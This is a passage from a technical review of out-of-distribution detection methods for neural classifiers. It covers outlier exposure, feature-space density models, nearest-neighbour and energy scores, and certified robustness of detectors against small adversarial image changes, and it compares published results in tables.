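On average, all the methods do much better than an ordinary classifier, and the differences between them are small. Outlier exposure reduced the share of celebrity faces that the CIFAR-10 network accepted from 76% to under 1%, and the share of house numbers from 48% to 10%. The averages somewhat overstate how well the methods work because they include two kinds of artificial noise, which most of the methods detected almost perfectly.

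The network trained on CIFAR-100 accepted more near-OOD images, taken from CIFAR-10, after every kind of outlier training than before it. The discriminator accepted 95.3% of them, as expected from a score with no information. The scores that use r alone did worst on these images, although they are the best possible when the anomalies match the outliers. CIFAR-10 photographs evidently resemble those in CIFAR-100 more than those in OpenImages, so the classifier's own uncertainty was more useful for detecting them. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend r · m as the safest choice when the anomalies are unknown, but leave open whether outlier exposure's score could be better in some situations.

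Training the two tasks together also improved detection. For CIFAR-10, combining r and m in outlier exposure's formula gave an average FPR@95 of 16% with shared inner layers and 21% with two separate networks. The shared network's ordinary class probabilities, which no outlier had directly influenced, also reduced the rate from 53% to 29%. Learning to recognise outliers seems to have given the network features that ordinary classification does not require.

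### The choice of outliers

The choice of outliers made more difference than the choice of method. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were selected, after removing CIFAR images from it. The CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure accepted 26% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 63% for an ordinary classifier. These outliers came from almost the same source as the test images, an advantage that few users would have. Even so, the CIFAR-100 network trained with outlier exposure accepted 80% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82% without it. The main experiments used OpenImages because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it for containing offensive images.

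House numbers made poor training outliers. A discriminator that learned to separate them from CIFAR-10 recognised every new house number, but it accepted 73% of other OOD images on average, compared with about 66% for an ordinary classifier. The task was so easy that the network could solve it with features that only house numbers have.

An irrelevant detail can have the same effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shrinking the outliers and the training images with different methods was enough to ruin detection. The discriminator learned to recognise traces of the shrinking method, so it classified its training data perfectly but failed on new collections.

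Synthetic outliers don't require a collection, but they too can be easy to recognise for the wrong reasons. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from television static, its loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data. It then detected static perfectly but had an average AUROC of 0.46 on seven other collections, slightly worse than guessing. A discriminator trained with copies of CIFAR-10 images as outliers, with 10% of their pixels changed, did little better, averaging 0.53.

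BootOOD, from 2025, places its synthetic outliers closer to the training data by mixing the features of known classes, but it too depends on a guess about where anomalies lie. Its mixtures would poorly represent an animal whose features match those of a single known class, like the dogs that a network mistook for cats.

Li and colleagues show that the benefit of training on a small set of real outliers can be narrow. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra anomaly class made up of cups and skyscrapers. When they tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes, the extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. With so few examples, training did little to make the network learn what distinguishes one small animal from another.

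Using only two classes of outlier is a severe test, and the OpenImages results show that a large, varied collection helps with many kinds of anomaly. Zhang and Wischik suspect that such collections work well because they resemble or overlap with the test anomalies, but they say that how stand-ins generalise is still an open question. The CIFAR-100 results are consistent with their suspicion, since millions of varied outliers did not help the network detect unfamiliar classes in photographs much like those it was trained on.

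### The cost to classification

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using a set of small photographs called TIN-597 as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six collections with semantic shift, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift, when images of familiar classes came from other collections or were altered by effects such as blur, fog and noise.

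The ideal solution does not predict this loss. Under outlier exposure, the probability of each class is r · p(k|x) + (1 − r)/K, so the class with the highest p(k|x) stays on top as long as r is above zero. But its lead can become very small. Suppose an ordinary classifier with ten classes gives a blurred photo of a dog 80% for dog and 20% for cat, and the blur makes the photo look like an outlier, with r = 0.05. The ideal probabilities after outlier exposure are 13.5% for dog and 10.5% for cat. A small error in the trained network could then change the answer to cat, which may explain part of the drop.

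Li and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell as well, but this drop seems avoidable. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure and 95.2% without it. On CIFAR-100, a background class raised accuracy from 77.2% to 77.6%, while energy fine-tuning lowered it to 73.5%. They did not measure accuracy under covariate shift, so their results do not show whether a separate output for outliers would keep the classifier's answer correct for the blurred dog.

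How much that answer matters depends on what happens to flagged images. If a person checks each one, a wrong label on a blurred dog does little harm, although checking takes time. If the system has to act on the label, as when a camera lens gets dirty on the road, detecting more foreign objects may not justify misclassifying more familiar ones.

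## What happens when the density is modelled over learned features?

A density model can use feature vectors instead of pixels. A trained network, called the encoder, turns each training image into a feature vector, and the density model learns how these vectors are distributed. It then scores a new image by the density at that image's vector. The encoder may be the classifier itself or another network trained on a larger dataset. These detectors belong to both families, because they model the data but use only the information the encoder keeps.

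### Distances that are already densities

Mahalanobis distance is already a score of this kind. If the features z of class c follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and shared covariance Σ, then

log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + constant

The constant is the same for every class and input, so the class with the smallest distance gives z the highest density. The density of the whole training set would sum the contributions of all classes. If all K contributions were equal, the sum would be K times the largest one. For 1,000 classes, that is a difference of 6.9 nats in log density, which is usually small compared with the differences in distance.

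Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, extend the argument to nearest neighbours. If the k-th nearest of n training vectors lies at distance r, a ball of radius r around the input holds a share k/n of the training data. Dividing this share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the density. For vectors of m features scaled to length 1, the volume grows roughly as r to the power m − 1, so

log p(z) ≈ −(m − 1) log r + constant

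A larger distance always means a lower density. Lin and Gu conclude that both methods implicitly assume anomalies are evenly spread. Relative Mahalanobis distance avoids this assumption because it subtracts the distance to an overall normal distribution. This amounts to a likelihood ratio in which that distribution stands in for the distribution of anomalies.

### What the energy score leaves undetermined

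Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, read a density over inputs from the logits themselves. They define the joint density of an input x and a class k as exp(f_k(x))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Summing over the classes gives

log p(x) = log Σ exp(f_k(x)) − log Z

The first term is the energy score. Z is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

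This density is defined from the energy score, and ordinary training gives little reason to expect it to match the training distribution. Adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy score but not the loss, and the number can differ from image to image. For any positive density q(x), adding log q(x) minus the energy score to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but makes the new energy score log q(x). The same loss is therefore compatible with any positive density, including one that favours aeroplanes over cats and dogs. The network's design and the way it learns make some of these densities more likely than others, which may be why the energy score often works.

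Grathwohl and colleagues remove this freedom by training the network to raise log p(x) as well. Each training step raises the energy score of training images and lowers the score of images the model generates. The model generates these images by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the score, adding a little noise each time. The resulting model, JEM, labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network. Most of that drop in accuracy came from removing batch normalization, a standard component. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the training data.

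| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, top probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, top probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM no longer ranks house numbers above familiar photographs, but its density does worse than its confidence on all three collections. The generated images only approximate the model's distribution, so a poor fit could be part of the reason.

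### Fitting a density to the features

Other researchers leave the encoder unchanged and fit a separate density model to its features. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fitted Glow, a normalizing flow, to the last features of ordinary classifiers. They scaled each feature vector to length 1 and trained the flow for one pass through the data. They compared it with confidence scores, including ReAct, which clips the largest features before computing the energy.

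Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues used a diffusion model to compute the density of learned features, treating the model's generating process as a continuous flow (*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, 2025). Training on ImageNet features took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, far less time than training a diffusion model on images. One version ignores labels, and another computes the density given the classifier's predicted class.

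Järve and colleagues fitted a variational diffusion model, which also learns how quickly to add noise, to the 512 features of a ResNet-18. They tested it on the standard OpenOOD benchmarks, including one with ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table compares the AUROC of each density with the best other score in the same study.

| Density model and encoder | Training data | OOD data | Density | Best other score |
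|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Textures | 0.982 | 0.904 (ReAct) |
| Flow, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Wildlife photographs | 0.818 | 0.964 (ReAct) |
| Diffusion, vision transformer | ImageNet | Average of four collections | 0.952 | 0.962 (ViM) |
| Diffusion given the class, vision transformer | ImageNet | Average of four collections | 0.964 | 0.962 (ViM) |
| Variational diffusion, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.906 (nearest neighbours) |
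| Variational diffusion, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.935 (ViM) |
| Variational diffusion, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.837 (rescaled softmax) |

Densities over features can compete with the best proxy signals, but a flexible density model improves little on a simple one. On the vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.960. On near OOD for CIFAR-10, relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.898, compared with 0.873 for the diffusion model. Cook and colleagues' main baselines did not include a feature distance, so their large gain on textures may come more from the features than from the flow.

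The diffusion model did worst on ImageNet-200, where it was little better than chance. A single normal distribution that ignored correlations between features reached 0.709. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. A different score, which compares denoising errors across the classifier's five most probable classes, reached 0.809 on the same dataset, but it combines the diffusion model with the classifier's predictions and is not a density.

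*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) calls a nearest-neighbour score "embedding density". The score is the average cosine similarity between an image's features and those of its nearest ImageNet training images, and a single neighbour worked best for detection. The features came from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The score's AUROC was 0.587 against ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and 0.851 against ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The energy score of a ResNet-101 reached 0.592 and 0.900 on the same two datasets.

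Both tests measure covariate shift, because Kazanskii and Kasianov kept only the ObjectNet classes that also occur in ImageNet. A low AUROC therefore doesn't count against a detector meant to find only new classes. The comparison with the energy score also changes both the encoder and the score, as Kazanskii and Kasianov acknowledge.

### Why features help

House numbers are much easier to detect when the density is modelled over features instead of pixels. A diffusion model of CIFAR-10 pixels detected them with an AUROC of 0.064, whereas Järve and colleagues' model of CIFAR-10 features reached 0.933. Ding and colleagues report the same contrast and attribute the earlier failures to background statistics and low-level details such as colour and texture. The smoothness of a plain wall is little help in classifying animals and vehicles, so a network trained to do that may learn features that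 largely omit what made house numbers easy to predict.

An encoder also gives many images nearly the same features, so the density of a feature vector reflects the total probability of all those images. In the earlier example, a model gives 99% of its probability to a million familiar images and 1% to 10,000 unfamiliar ones, so each unfamiliar image is slightly more likely than each familiar one. If an encoder maps all the familiar images to one vector and all the unfamiliar ones to another, the two vectors have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The familiar images now correctly rank higher, although the model hasn't changed. Real encoders don't separate images so neatly, and a small region of feature space can still have a high density.

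Density is best at detecting anomalies that are spread evenly over the space it models, and using features also changes what those anomalies look like. They would be unusual combinations of learned properties, such as fur with wheels, rather than the television static they resemble in pixel space. That seems a better guess about foreign objects, but nobody has shown that real anomalies are spread this way. It describes near-OOD inputs poorly, because their features tend to be close to those of a known class.

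The choice of coordinates still matters. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 raised the AUROC of Cook and colleagues' flow from 0.58 to 0.86 when separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. They argue that an excellent picture of a cat can have an unusually long feature vector, which makes it look improbable even though its content is familiar. With a transformer as the encoder, however, scaling reduced the AUROC against photographs of places from 0.80 to 0.77.

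### Does a better fit help here?

Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features. Versions that fit held-out images from the training distribution better were also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which they contrast with the results for pixels. But Cook and colleagues found the opposite in feature space. Their flow's AUROC for detecting images of house numbers fell from 0.961 after one pass through the data to 0.844 after 1,000. The AUROC peaked long before the fit to held-out images began to worsen, so ordinary overfitting cannot fully explain the decline.

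Scaling may have contributed to this decline. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. This surface has no volume, so a flow over the full space can keep raising the density of these vectors by concentrating probability ever closer to it. The scaled features of house numbers lie on the same surface, so their likelihood would rise too. Cook and colleagues observed rising likelihoods for OOD images during training but did not test this explanation.

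The densities are inexact even over a few thousand features. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) fitted one diffusion model to the raw features of a ResNet-50 and another to the same features after standardizing each to mean 0 and variance 1. Standardizing multiplies every density by the same constant, so exact densities would rank the images in the same order with either set of features. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 0.697 with raw features and 0.770 with standardized ones, a difference that must come from how well the models learned. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats density estimation on DINOv2 features as unreliable in so many dimensions, and measures the angle to the nearest class mean instead.

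### The encoder matters more than the density model

Ding and colleagues ran the same density model on nine general-purpose encoders. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD collections, with ImageNet as the training data.

| Encoder | How it learned | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | With labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| Swin (transformer) | With labels | 0.916 | 0.922 |
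| DeiT (transformer) | With labels | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ResNet-50d (convolutional) | With labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| RepVGG (convolutional) | With labels | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| BiT (convolutional) | With labels | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| MAE (transformer) | Without labels, on ImageNet | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO (transformer) | Without labels, on ImageNet | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | Without labels, on 142 million images | 0.932 | 0.931 |

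Changing the encoder can shift the AUROC by 0.3, while changing the method shifts it by less than 0.07. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, did better than five of the six encoders trained with them, so good results do not depend on labels. MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, a task that rewards visual detail. Its features worked well for detecting textures, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the AUROC for wildlife photographs was only 0.41, meaning they tended to be scored as more familiar than ImageNet's own images.

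The diffusion density did poorly on all three convolutional encoders. Ding and colleagues suggest that these encoders' 2,048 or more features need a larger density model, and note that the features have a lopsided distribution because the network sets negative activations to zero. Neither point explains why DeiT scored 0.12 lower than ViT, which has the same architecture and the same number of features (768). Ding and colleagues list both as trained on ImageNet-21K, whereas Kazanskii and Kasianov list only ImageNet for DeiT. If the second account is right, ViT's broader training data may explain part of its advantage.

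Cook and colleagues compared 80 ImageNet classifiers as encoders, using textures as the anomalies. Their flow detected the textures better when images of the same class had similar features (a correlation of 0.72) and worse when the features as a whole were more spread out (−0.68). The similarity of features within classes had almost no correlation with classification accuracy, so choosing the most accurate classifier would not reliably give the best encoder for detection.

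An encoder that works well for detecting one kind of shift can be nearly useless for detecting another. Bhuyan compared DINOv2 and the ResNet-50 with CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. The table gives the AUROC of diffusion densities over standardized features, with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The last column is for CIFAR-10 images altered by effects such as blur and noise.

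| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Altered CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2's 0.568 is an advantage if the detector should flag new classes and accept altered images of familiar ones, although Bhuyan treats it as a blind spot.

To cover every kind of shift, Bhuyan converts each density into the share of held-out familiar images that score lower, then uses the smallest share across the encoders as the score. An image therefore gets a low score if its density is unusually low under any one encoder. This gave an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all four kinds of shift tested. Bhuyan proves that, at a given threshold, the combination catches at least as many anomalies as any single encoder. But it also raises more false alarms. Three independent detectors with a false alarm rate of 5% each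 would together flag 14% of familiar images. To bring the total back to 5%, each would have to flag only 1.7%. An anomaly that stands out under only one encoder would then need a lower density to be flagged than if that encoder were used alone.

No density model can restore a distinction that the encoder's features lack, such as the one between cats and dogs in the network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. *AP-OOD* (2026), a detector for sequences of feature vectors, relies on the inference that an input with improbable features is itself improbable. This holds because an input cannot be more probable than the set of all inputs that share its features. The reverse does not hold, since a rare input can have common features. The argument needs more care for continuous inputs, because densities are not probabilities.

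### Had the encoder already seen the anomalies?

An encoder's training set of 142 million images probably includes many of the objects that a test counts as unfamiliar. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) uses the term PT-OOD ("pre-trained OOD") for inputs that are outside the classifier's training distribution but similar to the encoder's training data. The density model is still fitted only to familiar images, but the encoder may already have learned features that separate the unfamiliar ones from them.

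Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute most of DINOv2's advantage over DINO to its broader data. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a classifier's accuracy rose when they discarded images far from the training data. With the same number of features, DINOv2 did better than DINO by 0.04 to 0.07, while using a larger version of DINO added only 0.01 to 0.03. But the two models also differ in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

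Medical images show more clearly what exposure can do. Ding and colleagues fitted their density to slides of tissue without tumours and treated tumours as OOD. The AUROC was 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, and rose to 0.815 and 0.894 with two encoders trained on tissue slides. One of these used slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, so its training data almost certainly included tumours, although without labels.

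For a hospital, this exposure is an advantage, because tumours are the anomalies it expects. But the same detector might not recognise a condition missing from all the slides. Similarly, when the encoder is trained on web data, a benchmark of common objects may not show how the detector handles something new to both the classifier and the encoder. Testing that would require training the same encoder with and without the anomalous classes and comparing the results.

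### Text and stand-ins in feature space

Lin and Gu use pretraining data in another way, as a stand-in out-distribution. Their method, FLatS, detects requests that a chatbot was not built to handle, such as a request for the weather when it knows only about music and books. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify known requests and stored the features of the training sentences and of sentences from Wikipedia, part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. With scores reversed so that higher means more familiar, the score is

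0.5 × distance to Wikipedia − distance to the training requests

where each distance is to the tenth-nearest stored sentence. The table gives the AUROC on four collections of requests.

| Score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | Banking77 | Snips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.957 | 0.754 | 0.834 | 0.792 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.926 | 0.943 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.975 | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.944 |
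| FLatS | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.980 |

Most of the improvement over the classifier's confidence came from using features, and the Wikipedia term added a smaller gain. The term also improved every other score that Lin and Gu tried on CLINC150. This is encouraging because Wikipedia articles hardly resemble requests to a chatbot, so the stand-in data did not have to look like the anomalies to be useful.

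FLatS has the form of a likelihood ratio but does not compute one. By Lin and Gu's derivation, log density depends on the logarithm of the nearest-neighbour distance, so a ratio of densities would compare logarithms. Suppose one request is 0.2 from the training data and 0.5 from Wikipedia, while another is 0.4 and 1.0 away. Both are 2.5 times as far from Wikipedia as from the training data, so their estimated density ratios are equal. Yet FLatS scores them 0.05 and 0.10, which makes the second look more familiar.

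With large language models, researchers can describe anomalies instead of collecting them. In their survey *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xu and Ding (2024) found that researchers had not yet widely prompted such models to say directly whether an input was OOD. Many instead used CLIP, whose features for images and text share one space, to compare a picture with the names of the known classes. If the names of possible unknown classes are added, an unfamiliar picture can match one of them better than it matches any known class.

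Xu and Ding describe an early test in which Fort and colleagues gave CLIP names related to the actual OOD classes, which a deployed system would not have. Later methods choose words far in meaning from the known classes, or ask a language model to suggest likely unknown classes. These names stand in for the out-distribution, so the detector again depends on a guess about the anomalies. It is harder to guess the name of a fault that no one has yet described than to guess "aeroplane" for a classifier of cats and dogs.

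## What can be guaranteed far from the training data or against an attacker?

The results so far are averages over particular collections of OOD inputs. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on such a collection may still accept an input far from all the training data, or one that an attacker has altered to get past it. Only a proof can rule out such cases, and one of the first proofs showed that a classifier's ordinary confidence score fails to do so.

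### Why confidence rises far from the data

Most image classifiers consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that as an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the probability the network assigns to some class approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have logits that change in exactly the same way throughout some region.

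The proof uses the fact that every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant as long as the same units stay switched on. The on-off patterns therefore divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. A straight line outward from the origin can't return to a convex region after leaving it, and because the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually stay in one. There each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit.

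Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and has the logits max(0, x) for class A and 2·max(0, x − 2) for class B. At x = 3 the logits are 3 and 2, so A has a probability of 73%. At x = 6 they are 6 and 8, and B has 88%. At x = 15 they are 15 and 26, and B has 99.998%, even if no training input was larger than 5. The theorem needs its condition because of cases like negative inputs, where both logits are zero and the probabilities stay at 50% however far out the input is. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network.

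Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays the rise in confidence. The maximum logit and the energy score can fail in the same way, since both are about 26 at x = 15. The distance from an input's features to the class means is safer here, because it keeps growing if the features keep changing along the line.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range. But Hein and colleagues found that this limit gave little protection. They scaled up images of random noise until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across four datasets. When they moved the pixel values back into the allowed range, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. Training the network to be unsure about noise, and about the small changes to it that raised confidence most, reduced this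 share to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 but only to 50% for house numbers.

### Letting a density override the classifier

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fixed the problem by adding explicit densities. Their model, CCU, gives class k the probability

r(x) · p_k(x) + (1 − r(x))/K, where r(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + λq(x)]

Here p_k(x) is the ordinary classifier's probability, K is the number of classes, p(x) and q(x) are the modelled densities of the training data and of a stand-in out-distribution, and λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to familiar inputs. An ideal network trained with outlier exposure would learn the same formula. CCU builds the formula into the model, so r(x) no longer depends on how a ReLU network extrapolates. Since p_k(x) is at most 1, no class can receive a probability above 1/K + r(x)(K − 1)/K.

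Both densities are mixtures of 100 normal distributions, and every component of q must be wider than every component of p. Far from the data, both densities are close to zero, but p falls faster, so r(x) also approaches zero and the probability of each class approaches 1/K. If the components of p were wider, r(x) would approach 1 and the classifier would again be overconfident.

The table applies the formula to the two-class example. The training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the stand-in has the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, and λ is 1.

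| Input | Classifier's top probability | r(x) | Combined top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.67 | 65% |
| 6 | 88% | 0.064 | 52% |
| 9 | 99.3% | 0.000003 | 50.0001% |

The combination lowers confidence but never changes which class the classifier ranks first. Accuracy still fell somewhat, because Meinke and Hein trained the classifier and the densities together. The error rate rose from 5.6% for an ordinary network to 5.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

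They chose normal mixtures because nobody knew how to control the density of a flow or a variational autoencoder far from the data. But a normal mixture over pixels is a crude model of images. It can distinguish digits from static but hardly from letters. When it misclassifies an OOD input as familiar, r(x) is close to 1 and the classifier's confidence passes through almost unchanged. The guarantee is therefore of little use for near-OOD inputs.

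### What a Bayesian last layer guarantees

A cheaper remedy leaves the trained network as it is and treats only its last layer as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this for two classes. If the last layer's weights follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and φ is the feature vector, the confidence is approximately 1/(1 + e^−|z|), where

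z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to α. The numerator and the square root then grow at the same rate, so z levels off. If s is the smallest standard deviation of the weights in any direction, the limit of |z| is at most 1.6 · ‖μ‖/s.

This keeps the confidence below 1 but doesn't bring it down to one half. If ‖μ‖ and s are both 2, the limit is at most 83%. With the same ‖μ‖ and s = 0.2, the bound is 99.99999%, which is practically no guarantee.

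Experiments with ten classes, which the theorem does not cover, gave mixed results. Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks on images of static multiplied by 2,000. For a CIFAR-10 network, the Bayesian last layer reduced the mean confidence on these images from 99% to 17% and raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 1.00. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the mean confidence stayed at 99.9% and the AUROC was 0.10. Treating the weights of every layer as uncertain, with a more detailed covariance, raised the digit network's AUROC to 0.97. Kristiadi and colleagues had also used static to choose the width of the prior, so the test favoured their methods.

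*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, removes the remaining confidence by adding a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of its square. The denominator of z then outgrows the numerator, so z approaches zero and the classes become equally probable. The function can be added to a trained network without affecting predictions near the data.

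### Small deliberate changes

An attacker can make a detector accept an OOD image it would otherwise flag by making small changes chosen to raise the detector's score. Meinke and Hein tested this with images of static, which most detectors easily flag. Around each image they computed a region in which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1 times its minimum, and checked that these regions contained no training or test images. They then searched each region for the input that each detector scored as most familiar. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

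| Detector | Ordinary static | Altered static |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.966 | 0.000 |
| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Training on altered outliers (ACET) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CCU | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CCU was bound to do best, because its own guarantee defined the regions. But the other rows show that an average can reveal little about the worst case. Mahalanobis distance separated ordinary static from photographs perfectly, yet it scored every altered image as closer to the training data than a typical photograph. Feature distance may grow as inputs move away from the data, but small changes to an input can still move its features close to a class mean.

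CCU fails when the altered images start closer to the training data. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found that its AUROC for distinguishing digits from letters fell from 0.929 to 0.031 when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of only 0.01, its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 fell from 0.930 to 0.233, while static remained perfectly detectable.

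Replacing the mixture with a deep density model would not remove the weakness. Meinke and Hein note that deliberately altered inputs can fool generative models too, and lowering an image's contrast was enough to raise the likelihood Glow assigned to it.

A detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, re-examined networks from ACET and a similar method, ATOM, for which earlier work had reported near-perfect robustness. Using stronger attacks that made smaller changes to the images, they reduced the AUROC of both CIFAR-100 networks to 0.002 against CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 network from ACET did much better, with an AUROC of 0.805 against CIFAR-100 images.

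### Certified bounds around an OOD input

A certified bound on a classifier's confidence holds for every change to the input up to a given size, including changes no known attack would find. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein computed such bounds with interval arithmetic. If each pixel may change by up to 0.01, its value lies in a known interval, and the network's weights turn these intervals into intervals for the next layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest value is 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.9 and its smallest is 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) + 1 = 0.9. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper bound on the confidence.

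The ceiling is often too high because the method ignores the fact that units depend on the same pixels. Suppose one unit outputs a, which can vary over a range of 0.2, and another outputs 1 − a. Their sum is always 1, but adding their intervals allows anything from 0.8 to 1.2. These errors build up with depth. GOOD, the training method of Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, therefore uses fairly shallow networks and directly lowers the ceiling on a large collection of outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 was guaranteed to give no class more than 22.7%, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.01. The lowest possible ceiling is 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

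Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein report that GOOD loses almost no accuracy, since both it and ordinary training reach about 90% on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues object that GOOD limits accuracy severely, since a standard network reaches 95%. Both are right. GOOD loses accuracy because it is restricted to architectures that interval arithmetic can handle, and the first comparison gave the ordinary classifier the same restricted architecture.

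Meinke and colleagues largely avoid this drawback by certifying only a small discriminator between familiar images and outliers. Their method, ProoD, uses the discriminator's output as r(x) in the same formula as CCU, and the classifier can have any architecture. With ten classes, if r(x) can't exceed 0.2 for any permitted change to the input, no class can receive a probability above 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%.

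ProoD also keeps confidence low far from the data, without a density model. Its discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU units that feed it can't have negative outputs. As those outputs grow along a line away from the data, r(x) can only fall towards zero. The proof requires at least one output to keep growing, which held in every case that Meinke and colleagues checked.

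The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with OpenImages as the training outliers and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. For outlier exposure, the worst-case AUROC is the lowest that attacks achieved, so the true value may be lower. For the other two methods, it is a proven lower bound. The version of GOOD shown was trained with the worst-case penalty on only 80% of the outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, worst case | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, worst case |
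|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.911 | 0.009 | 0.973 | 0.000 |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.767 | 0.471 | 0.908 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.461 | 0.983 | 0.533 |

An AUROC near 0.5 normally means a detector is guessing, but here an attacker has altered every OOD image to look as familiar as possible, which brings an unprotected detector's AUROC close to zero. The guarantees vary widely between tasks. A GOOD network that classifies house numbers, trained with the worst-case penalty on all the outliers, had a proven minimum AUROC of at least 0.97 against three collections of photographs, even with changes of up to 0.03. ProoD on CIFAR-100 had a proven minimum of only 0.17 against CIFAR-10 images.

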